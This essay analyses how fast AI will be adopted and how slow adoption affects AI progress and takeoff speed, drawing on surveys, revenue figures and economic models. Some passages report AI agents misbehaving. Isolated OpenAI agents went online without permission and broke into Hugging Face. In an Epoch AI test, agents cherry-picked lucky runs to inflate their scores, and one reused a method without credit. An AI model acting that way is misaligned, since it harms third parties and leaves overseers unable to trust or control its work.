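The early dip in the J-curve is hard to use as evidence that AI will succeed, because a useless technology would also lower productivity while firms tried to make it work. It helps to know whether firms are redesigning their work. According to Brookings, Canadian businesses that use AI have reported training staff and developing new workflows, as the J-curve would predict. These reports do not show how large the eventual gain will be.

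### The "normal technology" view

In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known case that AI will spread slowly. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because each advance must pass through several stages before it changes anything.

Their essay distinguishes the *invention* of new AI methods, *innovation* in products that use them, *adoption* by a person or firm, and *diffusion* through society. Their newsletter, which they renamed AI as Normal Technology in September 2025, describes the last two slightly differently, as users learning what to do with AI and institutions adapting to it. In slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrated the stages with programming:

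| Stage | Example | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models | Hardware, cost, and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Unreliable AI, costly mistakes, and knowledge that organizations have not written down |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | The time users need to change their habits and learn the risks |
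| Adaptation | Extreme personalization | Changes to organizations, norms and laws, which often need many people to agree |

The need to learn safely from experience limits how fast developers can improve AI products. AlphaZero mastered board games in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars could drive in harder conditions and collect better data, but this took more than two decades because a mistake could kill someone. The essay argues that other industries will need their own loops, and that individual organizations may also need their own for complex tasks because firms are reluctant to share sensitive data.

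Where mistakes can do serious harm, buyers have good reason to adopt AI slowly. Epic, a maker of hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and it seemed accurate in internal tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which made sepsis easy to predict in testing but didn't help with patients whom doctors had not yet treated. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of software to predict people's behavior, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on simple statistical methods several decades old.

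Adaptation can take even longer because no single firm controls it. According to the AI as Normal Technology newsletter, air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of not modernizing it are obvious.

### What its authors say about recent progress

The two authors insist that their argument does not depend on AI progress slowing down. In 2025, some readers came to agree with it because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them. The authors replied that these readers had misunderstood the argument, and that by the same reasoning a breakthrough should not count against it.

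They have kept to this position during the rapid progress of 2026. In May, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI as Normal Technology*, acknowledged mounting evidence that agents can do some kinds of task for very long periods with little or no help, but still expected AI to affect jobs slowly. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, said they expected AI to keep improving quickly, but that human and organizational change would limit the pace more than AI's capabilities would. They also see a growing gap between tasks whose answers are easy to check and open-ended tasks. In their own test of open-ended work, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading agents produced.

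In his July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds unless something breaks the pattern, such as AI that improves itself. Derek Thompson, a journalist who admires the essay and accepts that AI's effects on jobs have been slow so far, presents self-improvement as the main way the essay could be wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their thesis is more likely to fail if self-improvement succeeds, but they doubt it would remove the delays, because many of the obstacles lie outside the AI.

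That answer is convincing for air traffic control, but less so for the middle stages. A more reliable AI needs less checking, and one that asks good questions can learn a firm's unwritten rules sooner. The paper's own evidence includes a case where better design removed an obstacle quickly. In August 2025, almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said that fewer than 1% of free users and 7% of paying users chose them on a given day. GPT-5 then made the choice automatic, so users no longer had to learn when to select a reasoning model, and use rose dramatically within weeks.

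The prediction of "decades" is also based on how electricity, computers and the internet spread, and all three needed a lot of new equipment before most people could use them. AI reaches people through devices they already own. Narayanan and Kapoor think this has made AI spread only slightly faster, because changing habits and organizations takes most of the time. If equipment caused more of the past delay than they believe, AI could spread much faster than those technologies did.

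### What the surveys count

Estimates of how far AI has spread differ mostly because they count different things. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI. Brookings gives the bureau's result for February 2026, and Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports a newer one. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) covers employees, and McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* covers company profits. Yotzov and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for a working paper that Brookings summarizes.

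| Survey | Date | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | February 2026 | American businesses that used AI for any function in the past two weeks | about 17.5% |
| Census Bureau | reported December 2026 | American businesses that use AI | about 25% |
| Gallup | third quarter of 2026 | American employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% |
| Gallup | third quarter of 2026 | American employees who use AI at work daily | 16% |
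| McKinsey | August 2026 | Companies that report any effect of AI on operating profit | 37% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | February 2026 | Firms that actively use AI | about 70% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | February 2026 | Firms that saw no effect on productivity or employment in the past three years | about 90% |

Two surveys from the same month probably produced such different figures, 70% and 17.5% of firms, because they sampled different firms and asked different questions. Most businesses are small, many small ones tell the Census Bureau that AI is not applicable to them, and larger firms are more likely to use it. Until November 2025, the bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services, so older figures are not comparable with the ones above.

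The Census share has risen by nearly half in about ten months. New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. If business use follows the standard version of that curve at its recent pace, half of American firms will use AI by around the end of 2028 and 80% by the middle of 2031. This forecast is weak because it is based on only two data points. A firm also counts as a user even if its only use of AI is one employee drafting emails with a chatbot.

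The finding that nine in ten firms saw no effect from AI is good evidence that chatbots changed little in most firms, but weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. The survey covers the three years up to early 2026, and for most of that time firms had chatbots rather than agents that could work unaided for hours. The executives surveyed used AI for only about 1.5 hours a week, and they expected noticeable effects over the following three years.

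McKinsey's figure is more recent and is stronger evidence against fast change, because the share of companies reporting an effect on profit had stopped growing. It is consistent with the 90% figure, since a company can save money in one department and report an effect on profit without noticing any change in its overall productivity.

### Revenue tells a faster story

AI companies' sales have grown much faster than these surveys suggest. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts about AI. *Superforecasters*, people with excellent records of predicting events, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion of annualized revenue (usually the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve) by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the companies reached $100 billion by July. Superforecasters and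 the public underestimated AI's progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

The revenue figures may be too high. In September, news reports put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $70 billion, but that figure counted sales through partners in full. Axios' *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) reports that Anthropic counts its sales the same way. If Todd's total was $20 billion too high for this reason, the two companies together would still have been at $80 billion with five months of the year left.

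More recently, OpenAI's growth may have stalled. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, almost triple the figure a year earlier, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Two flat months after a year of near-tripling are too few to show that demand has stopped growing. Customers might also have moved to Anthropic or to cheaper models, in which case AI use would still be growing.

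Even the higher total is only about 0.1% of world output, and 1% of the $10 trillion a year that Davidson estimated AI could add once it could do 20% of cognitive tasks. AI revenue would grow from $100 billion to $10 trillion in a little over four years if it tripled every year, or in almost seven if it doubled every year. Sales could slow long before then, but at these growth rates AI could have a large economic effect within a decade, much sooner than electricity did.

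### Why use, revenue and productivity diverge

A technology can be popular and profitable for its makers without noticeably raising productivity, because use has to save a lot of working time before it affects the total:

gain in productivity ≈ share of working hours that involve AI × share of those hours that AI saves

Many people can use AI while spending only a small share of their working hours on it. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites an August 2024 study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The study estimated the resulting productivity gain at 0.125% to 0.875%, which implies that AI saved a quarter of the time people spent using it.

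Gallup finds that 16% of employees use AI daily. If they spend a quarter of their working hours on it and save a quarter of that time, productivity would rise by 1% in total. Economists would struggle to find a gain of that size, spread over several years, in national statistics. Early in 2026, American statisticians lowered their count of jobs for March 2025 by nearly 900,000, more than half a percent of all jobs. Brookings notes that this correction alone changes earlier estimates of productivity.

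Saved time also raises output only if workers use it to produce more. An employee who finishes a report an hour early may write a longer report, start something else or go home. In one survey that Brookings cites, American full-time workers spent as long fixing low-quality AI work as AI had saved them. And if a finished report has to wait for somebody else, the firm as a whole gains nothing. The newsletter adds that earlier software has already sped up many of the steps that AI can now do, so those steps were rarely the bottleneck. In a lawsuit, AI may help both sides write more, leaving neither better off.

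Revenue measures what customers pay, which can be more or less than what they gain. It can overstate gains in business productivity, because companies pay for trials that fail and consumers pay for chatbots they use at home. It can also understate them, because a firm that downloads a free model or switches to a cheaper one pays less for the same work, and a good tool may be worth several times its price. If customers gained five dollars for every dollar they spent, $100 billion of revenue would mean $500 billion of benefits, or 0.5% of world output.

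The figures are consistent because many people use AI, but few use it for much of their work, and fewer still work in firms that have reorganized around it. Revenue from AI shows that buyers see a lot of promise in it, and the rapid growth of that revenue is a reason to expect productivity gains. But the surveys show that most firms had not seen such gains by 2026.

### An AI that works like a remote employee

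The main reply to the slow view is that AGI would be more like a new colleague than an electric motor. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularized this idea in 2024 as the "drop-in remote worker". When a firm hires someone to work from home, it sets up an email account, grants access to the right files and has colleagues answer questions for a few weeks, all without redesigning its offices. American employers hire about 5 million people a month, so organizations can absorb new workers quickly when those workers can adapt to them.

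Firms could absorb AI workers even more easily. Once one copy of an AI had learned how a company operates, the company could run a thousand more copies with the same knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that each organization has to learn separately would still hold, because firms would not let an AI carry their secrets to competitors, but each firm would have to train its AI only once.

theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, a pseudonymous blogger's response to the essay, argues that the whole dispute comes down to whether AI will eventually be able to do everything a person can. If so, that includes managing other AIs, and no human work would remain to slow things down. The post also suggests a way to fill any gaps: pay people to let developers record them doing the task, then train the next model on the recordings. This could capture much of the unwritten knowledge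 in a workplace. But employees who expect the recordings to cost them their jobs may refuse, or ask for a lot of money.

The reply depends heavily on how capable the AI is, because only AI close to AGI could take over a whole job without the firm reorganizing the work. So both sides could be right at different times, since adoption could be slow for most of the capability takeoff and much faster near its end.

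### What agents have done at work

The best trials of AI at work test it as a tool rather than as a colleague. Brookings reports that in one field study, access to an AI assistant raised the number of problems customer-support workers resolved per hour by 15% on average, with the largest gains among beginners. But in a randomized trial by the research group METR, experienced programmers working on their own software projects took 19% longer when they could use AI. They used tools from early 2025, which are far weaker than today's, so the slowdown is little evidence of how AI affects programming at the end of 2026. It does show that people who know their work well can lose time instructing and checking an AI that doesn't.

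Software development is the closest thing to a test of how work changes once firms adopt AI, because AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies. Narayanan observes that these teams still need engineers and release software only moderately faster, and that it is unclear how much users have gained. He expects people to hand over any task they can specify clearly and keep the essential but hard-to-define work between those tasks. This is one critic's interpretation, not a measurement, and engineers have had only about a year to reorganize. But programming has plentiful data, quick feedback and enthusiastic adopters, so other jobs are unlikely to change faster at the same level of AI capability.

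In May 2026, Google announced that a team of agents had built an entire operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and their co-writers found that the prompt was thousands of lines long. Google had also built software to restart agents that got stuck, and had added safeguards after agents appeared to cheat in an earlier attempt. It did not publish the prompt or the code, so outsiders could not check how much the agents had copied from existing systems. The agents' labor cost very little, but people had to work out in great detail what to ask for and how to supervise the work. An AI that could truly work as a remote employee would do most of that itself, by asking questions and noticing when something had gone wrong.

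The AI researcher François Chollet, whom Thompson quotes, says that AI still cannot do any job that existed in 2022 from end to end, including translation and customer support. But AI can reduce employment in an occupation without doing the whole job. If three translators with AI can do the work of ten, seven may lose their jobs even though AI cannot replace the last three.

### Whether AI could manage its own rollout

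Much of the work of introducing AI is cognitive. An AI could write the software that connects a company's systems, read its manuals, interview its staff, propose a new process and train people to use it. AGI could do all of this by definition, and weaker systems can already do some of it. In the J-curve example, ten people spent two years on the redesign. If AI did their work in two months, the firm would lose less output and see the benefits much sooner.

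Before AI can work at an insurance company, someone there has to let it see customers' records and spend the company's money, and that person may want to see months of good results first. A manager whose department would shrink from 50 people to five has little reason to hurry. Cunningham and colleagues similarly note that people could still be employed in AI research after AI is able to replace them. AI can shorten these delays by explaining its work well and building a record of success, but owners and managers still decide when to give it permission.

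Tools that need no integration spread quickly. Brookings reports that the share of Singapore's small and medium-sized businesses using AI rose from 4.2% in 2023 to 14.5% in 2024, largely because generative AI tools became easy to get. An AI that could work like a good remote employee would also need no integration, and it would be far more useful. But firms need to trust an AI that can move money or sign contracts much more than a chatbot that drafts letters, so they might adopt it more slowly than Singapore's businesses adopted these tools.

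### New firms instead of reformed ones

Existing firms may not have to change for AI to spread if new firms replace them. A start-up has no old software to connect, no departments to shrink and no habits to break, so it can organize itself around AI from its first day. Competition would then spread the use of AI even if existing firms failed to reorganize, as long as customers were free to switch.

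Replacement still takes time, because a new firm starts small. If firms built around AI had 1% of an industry's sales and doubled that share every year, they would pass half in between five and six years. If they tripled it every year, they would need between three and four. The threat of being replaced might also push established firms to reform sooner. In rich countries, the gap in AI adoption between leading firms and the rest has been widening, according to OECD research cited by Brookings. If AI makes the leaders more productive, this gap could let them take business from the rest.

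The evidence from software does not yet suggest that AI will rapidly replace existing suppliers. Narayanan says that businesses have not dropped their software suppliers to build their own programs, as many people expected once AI could write code. Such a shift would have ruined much of the software industry. Customers also pay software companies for maintenance, security and someone to call when things break, so cheap code would not be enough to make them leave unless AI provided all of these too.

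New firms could take over some industries much faster than others. An AI-run firm that sold translation, advertising or bookkeeping over the internet could accept thousands of new customers in a week if it had enough computing power. A new bank would need a license and depositors' trust, and a new hospital would need a building, equipment and nurses. Government departments have no competitors, so AI can change them only as fast as the people in charge allow.

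## Whether slow adoption slows AI progress itself

If the economy takes ten years to adopt AI, AI could keep improving at its usual pace, or its progress could slow for lack of money. The outcome depends on two feedback loops. In the *inner loop*, AI helps a few companies do the research that produces better AI. In the *outer loop*, customers pay to use AI, or AI makes the whole economy richer, and the money buys chips and data for the next model. Slow adoption weakens the outer loop directly, because firms that don't use AI don't pay for it, but the inner loop can continue without those firms.

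Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, quote an argument that even if doctors and lawyers are slow to adopt AI, once AI can automate AI research, millions of automated researchers would solve whatever problems remain. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a world where daily life goes on much as before while 10 million AI researchers in a data center improve their own algorithms. It also allows that AI might instead earn too little to pay for more computing power, so that its progress gradually levels off.

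### Who has to adopt AI for each loop to work

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish three ways AI could speed up its own development:

| What AI improves | Who has to adopt AI | Main delay in each round | Chance that this loop alone could keep AI progress accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms and other software | AI companies | about 3 months, to train a new model | about 50% |
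| Chip technology | Chip designers, chipmakers and their equipment suppliers | many months, to bring the technology into factories and make enough chips | about 65% |
| Number of chips | Mines, builders and factories, using robots | years, to build new chip factories | about 80% |

The percentages are judgments based on limited data, and they leave out regulation and other human obstacles. The loops that need the most outside adoption are the most likely to sustain acceleration, but they are also the slowest. Chip technology is harder to automate than software partly because its specialists teach through apprenticeship and don't work for AI companies.

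Davidson's simulations suggest that wider economic growth adds little to the speed of takeoff. His best-guess takeoff lasts about 5 years with help from AI and about 12 years without it, a case he likens to companies building AI only for demonstrations. In the model, spending on the largest training run already grows by about 25% a year, and a rise in world economic growth from 3% to 7% a year adds only 4 percentage points to that rate. Even one year before full automation, when simulated world output doubles every 0.7 years, software doubles faster, about every ten weeks. But the model assumes that investors keep spending more regardless of what AI earns, so the simulations don't test the effect of a long revenue shortfall.

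### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep speeding up even if nobody added more human researchers or chips. They express the answer in elasticities. An *elasticity* is the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1%. For the inner loop, the condition is

effect of past discoveries on new ones + (effect of AI capability on new discoveries × effect of better algorithms on AI capability) > 1

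Suppose the first elasticity is 0.5. If a 1% improvement in algorithms makes AI 2% more capable, and each 1% gain in capability speeds up discoveries by 0.2%, the total is 0.5 + 0.2 × 2, or 0.9. Algorithms then improve at a slowing rate unless someone supplies more researchers or chips. If each 1% gain in capability sped up discoveries by 0.3% instead, the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate.

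To add the outer loop, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three terms:

research term + training term + experiment term > 1

The research term is the inner loop, adjusted for how much harder discoveries become as they accumulate. The training term covers income that pays for data and larger training runs. The experiment term covers income that pays for computing power to test ideas and run AI researchers, who then find better algorithms.

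Both economic terms are proportional to one elasticity, the percentage by which income rises when AI becomes 1% more capable. Slow adoption lowers that elasticity. If it fell to zero, both terms would disappear and leave the research term unchanged. (The formula assumes that spending on computing power and data grows in proportion to income.)

Nobody has measured the economic terms, but some invented values show how much adoption could matter:

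| Case | Research term | Economic terms | Total | Does progress keep accelerating? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate research loop, fast adoption | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | Yes |
| Moderate research loop, income responds half as much | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | No |
| Strong research loop, no extra income | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | Yes |

Adoption matters most while the research term is below 1. A modest contribution from outside the laboratory might then be enough to produce explosive growth. In a simulation from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), fully automating software research and automating just 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years.

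### How close AI research is to the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the research term by multiplying three numbers:

- **The return to research.** Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, while the people and computing power devoted to research have also roughly tripled. Dividing one growth rate by the other gives a return of 1.
- **The effect of algorithms on capability.** Doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points.
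- **The effect of capability on research.** This is the percentage by which research productivity rises with each point on the index, and there is almost no direct evidence for it.

They therefore calculate that the third number would have to be about 15% a point for algorithms to keep improving at the same rate. A doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points, which at 15% each roughly doubles research productivity, just enough to sustain that rate. Above 15%, progress accelerates. One point is a small step, the difference between Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

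Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. At the time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which makes the research term roughly 0.6. To reach the threshold, AI would have had to make research nearly ten times as productive over the same 16 points.

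The comparison is fragile, because plausible changes to the inputs can reverse it:

| Assumption | Gain needed per point | Gain achieved per point |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' figures | 15% | 9% |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year, not threefold | 7% | 9% |
| Research inputs grow fivefold a year, not threefold | 23% | 9% |
| AI has doubled productivity, not quadrupled it | 15% | 4% |
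| The whole fourfold gain came in the latest 8 points | 15% | 19% |

Cunningham and colleagues cite the tenfold figure, a 2026 estimate, but do not use it. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of the return to research between 1.2 and 1.9, which would lower the threshold to between 13% and 8%. But research inputs may now be growing faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

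The fourfold gain is very probably too high, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. The research group METR surveyed technical workers and found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even if the gain for engineers were fourfold, the gain for research would be smaller, because research also needs computing power for experiments. But an average over 16 points doesn't show whether the gain per point has risen recently, and Cunningham and colleagues think it has been rising. The calculation is therefore weak evidence that AI research had not passed the threshold by mid-2026, and it gives little indication of how soon it could.

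Until the research term passes 1, AI progress depends on a growing supply of people and chips, which somebody has to pay for. AI could make research several times faster even with the term below 1, but the improvement would not keep compounding on its own.

### Why AI research can escape most delays

An AI company can avoid most of the difficulties that slow AI's use in an insurance firm or a hospital. Its work is digital, and a computer can check much of it. The company controls its own code and records, so it needs no outsider's permission to connect an AI to them. Employees who use the AI can ask the colleagues who built it to fix problems. The company can try the AI's results without first winning customers' trust, and an AI that ruins an experiment usually wastes computing time rather than harming a patient.

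AI companies also have an unusually strong reason to hurry, because faster research gives them an advantage over their rivals. By August 2026, AI was doing 26% of Anthropic's research and development work without close human supervision, up from 1% in March, according to company figures that Chan and colleagues cite. They also calculate that once AI reaches expert level at AI research, a single leading company could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers on its existing chips, without needing new customers first. This assumes that each copy costs about as much to run as today's systems.

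Some delays remain. The *Technical primer* published by the British government's AI Security Institute on November 30, 2026, says that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Accidents could also make companies more careful about their own use of AI. Chan and colleagues describe a case in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work on security tests in isolation. Instead, the agents set up a shared message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A company that responded by checking every action its agents took would lose some of the speed it had gained.

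### Epoch AI's test of automated research

Fast adoption inside AI companies helps only as far as AI can do the research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the results of a test in which Epoch AI asked AI agents to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, trains a model to teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, whose training data did not include the paper on that method, and they had no internet access. Each agent got 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips, worth thousands of dollars, and had to come up with ideas, write the code, run experiments and improve on the results.

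GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. At similar training times, the model achieved 15%, apparently by copying existing techniques. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs and picked the luckiest results, and their records show they knew this would inflate their scores. Researchers who used such agents would have to check everything the agents reported, which would use up some of the time saved.

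Two newer models still didn't fully match the paper, even though they had probably seen it during training. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the human method, without mentioning where the idea came from. Claude Fable 5.1 started to rebuild it but stopped after several failed experiments. Carrying out an idea well must also have been difficult, since a shortage of good ideas can't explain these results.

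METR found a similar limit when it had agents speed up the training of a small language model. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found the first improvements cheaply but nearly stopped making progress once each attempt had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements at an estimated cost of about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. If agents quickly use up the easy discoveries, running a million of them may add much less than one would expect from their number.

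*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes Narayanan and Kapoor's test of open-ended research, in which agents also fell short. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing power to answer the main question of each unpublished paper. They did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected the results.

These tests are good evidence that AI could not run the whole inner loop alone in the second half of 2026. They are weaker evidence about how much AI speeds up human researchers, who can supply the judgment that the agents lacked. Epoch AI's test also used only one human method and chose it because it had succeeded. Most human researchers, given the same time and budget, would not have matched it either. Owen and Bye add that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. The main limit on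 the inner loop is therefore AI's ability, which is improving quickly.

### Where the inner loop needs money from outside

The inner loop may depend on the outer one even if AI becomes an excellent researcher. Many algorithmic improvements have helped large training runs much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this pattern with an extreme case, in which an algorithm helps only as far as the available computing power can exploit it. In that case, automated researchers might discover ten years' worth of better algorithms in a few months but gain little from most of them until someone bought more chips.

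They also give a reason to doubt that the dependence is permanent. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that make better use of a fixed supply, as university researchers with small budgets already do.

Experiments raise a similar problem. By one estimate, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. If testing an idea requires more computing power as models grow, experiments will become a bottleneck. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that, in that case, software alone could not produce an explosion in AI progress. If small experiments reliably predict what works in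 large models, a laboratory could keep making progress for much longer on the chips it already has, but the evidence does not settle whether they do.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that if AI progress still depends on more computing power, even minor obstacles to using AI would slow revenue growth and therefore AI progress. How much progress would slow depends on whether laboratories need the revenue or can raise the money elsewhere.

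### What investors would do if revenue lagged

So far, AI companies have paid for much of their growth with investors' money. Investors act on what they expect AI to earn, so a laboratory's budget can grow before adoption does. Davidson mentions that investment could rise because companies reinvest their revenue or because impressive demonstrations attract outside money. In the second case, a model that proves famous theorems could attract funding for its successor even if few businesses used it.

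Expectations cannot replace revenue forever. Suppose a company spends $80 billion a year, earns $40 billion, and wants to triple its spending every year. Investors will provide at most $1 trillion a year:

| | Revenue triples every year | Revenue doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the company reaches the investors' limit | 2.9 years | 2.5 years |
| Possible growth in spending over the following year | 100% | 18% |

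Slower revenue growth brings the limit forward by only about five months, because spending grows so fast in both cases. It matters far more after the limit is reached, when spending can grow only as fast as revenue allows. A capability takeoff that finished within two or three years might never reach the limit, but a longer one probably would.

If spending on computing power stopped growing, AI progress would slow but not stop. Higher spending has recently supplied about half the growth in effective compute. Without it, crossing Davidson's gap would take about eight years instead of four, not counting any help from AI. It could take longer if a lack of experiments also slowed improvements in algorithms, or less time if the inner loop became strong.

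Investors could also lose confidence suddenly. When the dot-com boom ended in 2000, telecom companies cut their investment sharply, but the cables they had laid stayed in the ground. An AI crash would likewise leave data centers full of chips. With too few customers to serve, a surviving laboratory could use more of its chips for research, so the inner loop might even speed up for a while. But the laboratory would still have to pay for electricity and salaries, and chips become outdated within several years, much sooner than cables do.

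Some developers don't depend on AI revenue. Google and Meta can pay for research out of their advertising profits, and governments might fund it for military reasons. Cunningham and colleagues do not know how strongly investors respond to better models, and ask for data on it. A year or two of disappointing AI revenue would probably do little to slow a well-funded laboratory, but five years of it would probably slow most of them, unless the inner loop had become self-sustaining by then.

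### How unused capability could arrive suddenly

If AI keeps improving while adoption lags, the difference between what AI could do and what it does will grow. Firms could later skip several generations of AI and adopt a much stronger one. How sudden this would be depends on how the deployment lag changes as AI improves:

impact takeoff ≈ capability takeoff + lag for AGI − lag for AI that can do 20% of tasks

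For a capability takeoff of three years, some possible lags give these results:

| Lag for AI that can do 20% of tasks | Lag for AGI | Impact takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5 years | 3 years |
| 5 years | 12 years | 10 years |
| 6 years | 4 years | 1 year |
| 10 years | 2 years | AGI comes into wide use five years before the weaker AI would have |

If the lag is the same for weak and strong AI, the impact starts later but takes the same length of time. Davidson thinks the lag could be longer for weaker AI, which would make the change more sudden. Stronger AI needs less redesign and checking, so the actual delay could be closer to the shortest possible. In the case shown in the table's last row, firms would never work with moderately capable AI, so they could not learn from its mistakes.

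Davidson's guess that the impact takeoff will last about ten years suggests the opposite. With a three-year capability takeoff, it implies that the final tasks take seven years longer to hand over than the early ones. These views could both be true if a given office adopts strong AI faster than weak AI, but the last tasks to change are those in hospitals, courts and ministries, where people have the most power to refuse.

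Davidson also considers AI that removes the delays, either by speeding up its own introduction or by taking power from the people who stand in its way. He expects AI to go from human-level to far beyond it in less than a year unless people deliberately slow it down. An organization that took five years to approve human-level AI could find that much more powerful systems already existed. Because of deployment lags, he thinks AI that could kill everyone might arrive before AI has actually added $10 trillion a year to the world economy, in which case economic statistics would give no warning of the danger.

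Even without legal or organizational barriers, companies would need enough chips to run many copies of the AI. Millions of copies would transform AI research but would be a small addition to the billions of people who work in the economy. If algorithms kept getting three times more efficient each year, the same chips could run 27 times as many copies after three years. Building robots and factories and running clinical trials would still take time, so the most sudden change would come in work that people do entirely on computers. The size of that change would depend partly on earlier AI revenue, because years of disappointing revenue would leave companies with fewer chips when the barriers fell.

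## What delays do to the link between arrival date and takeoff speed

Davidson's simulations give a median capability takeoff of 1.7 years if AGI needs little compute and arrives around 2034, and 2.9 years if it needs far more and arrives around 2043. Neither figure allows for the years that firms, regulators and builders may take to put AI to use. The lag formula turns each into an impact takeoff by adding the lag for AGI and subtracting the lag for AI that can do 20% of tasks, so only the difference between the two lags matters. The lags in this table are illustrations, not estimates:

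| Lag for AI that can do 20% of tasks | Lag for AGI | Impact takeoff if AGI is early | Impact takeoff if AGI is late | How much shorter the early takeoff is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5 years | 1.7 years | 2.9 years | 41% |
| 2 years | 10 years | 9.7 years | 10.9 years | 11% |
| 2 years | 1 year | 0.7 years | 1.9 years | 63% |

If the lag grows from 2 years to 10, both takeoffs last about a decade, and people living through them would hardly notice the difference in length. If the lag shrinks, both takeoffs are very fast, and the early one takes about a third as long as the late one.

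The second row is closest to Davidson's own guess of a ten-year impact takeoff. In that row, the early AGI of 2034 finishes transforming the economy around 2044, and the late AGI of 2043 around 2053. Early arrival still brings the change nine years sooner, but it is little help in predicting how fast the change will be.

### How much of the correlation survives

The early takeoff is 1.2 years shorter in every row of the table. Adding the same number of years to the takeoff in every possible future makes that difference smaller relative to the takeoff's total length, but it doesn't change the correlation between arrival date and takeoff length. The correlation weakens because nobody knows how large the lag difference will be, so it varies across possible futures.

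Suppose the lag difference has nothing to do with when AGI arrives or how long the capability takeoff lasts. Then it adds variation to the impact takeoff that the arrival date cannot explain, and

new correlation = old correlation × s_T ÷ √(s_T² + s_L²)

Here s_T is the standard deviation of the capability takeoff, a measure of how widely it varies, and s_L is the standard deviation of the lag difference. If s_T is 4 years and s_L is 8 years, the multiplier is 4 ÷ √80, or about 0.45. A correlation of 0.6 would fall to 0.27, and arrival date would explain about 7% of the variation in takeoff length instead of 36%.

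These inputs are reasonable but rough. The percentiles of Davidson's simulations imply a standard deviation of very roughly 4 years with the low training requirement and 6 with the high one. Using 6 raises the multiplier to 0.6. For the lag difference, a standard deviation of 8 years means that, if the average is 7, the change in the lag falls between a 1-year decrease and a 15-year increase in about two thirds of possible futures. If someone could predict the lag difference to within about 2 years, nearly 90% of the correlation would remain.

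Davidson found that the speed of capability takeoff depended most on the compute needed to train AGI, followed by the effective FLOP gap. The lag difference would probably matter more than either for impact takeoff. If the standard deviation is 4 years for capability takeoff and 8 years for the lag difference, the lag difference accounts for 80% of the variation in impact takeoff. Better estimates of training compute would then do little to narrow a forecast of how fast the economy will change.

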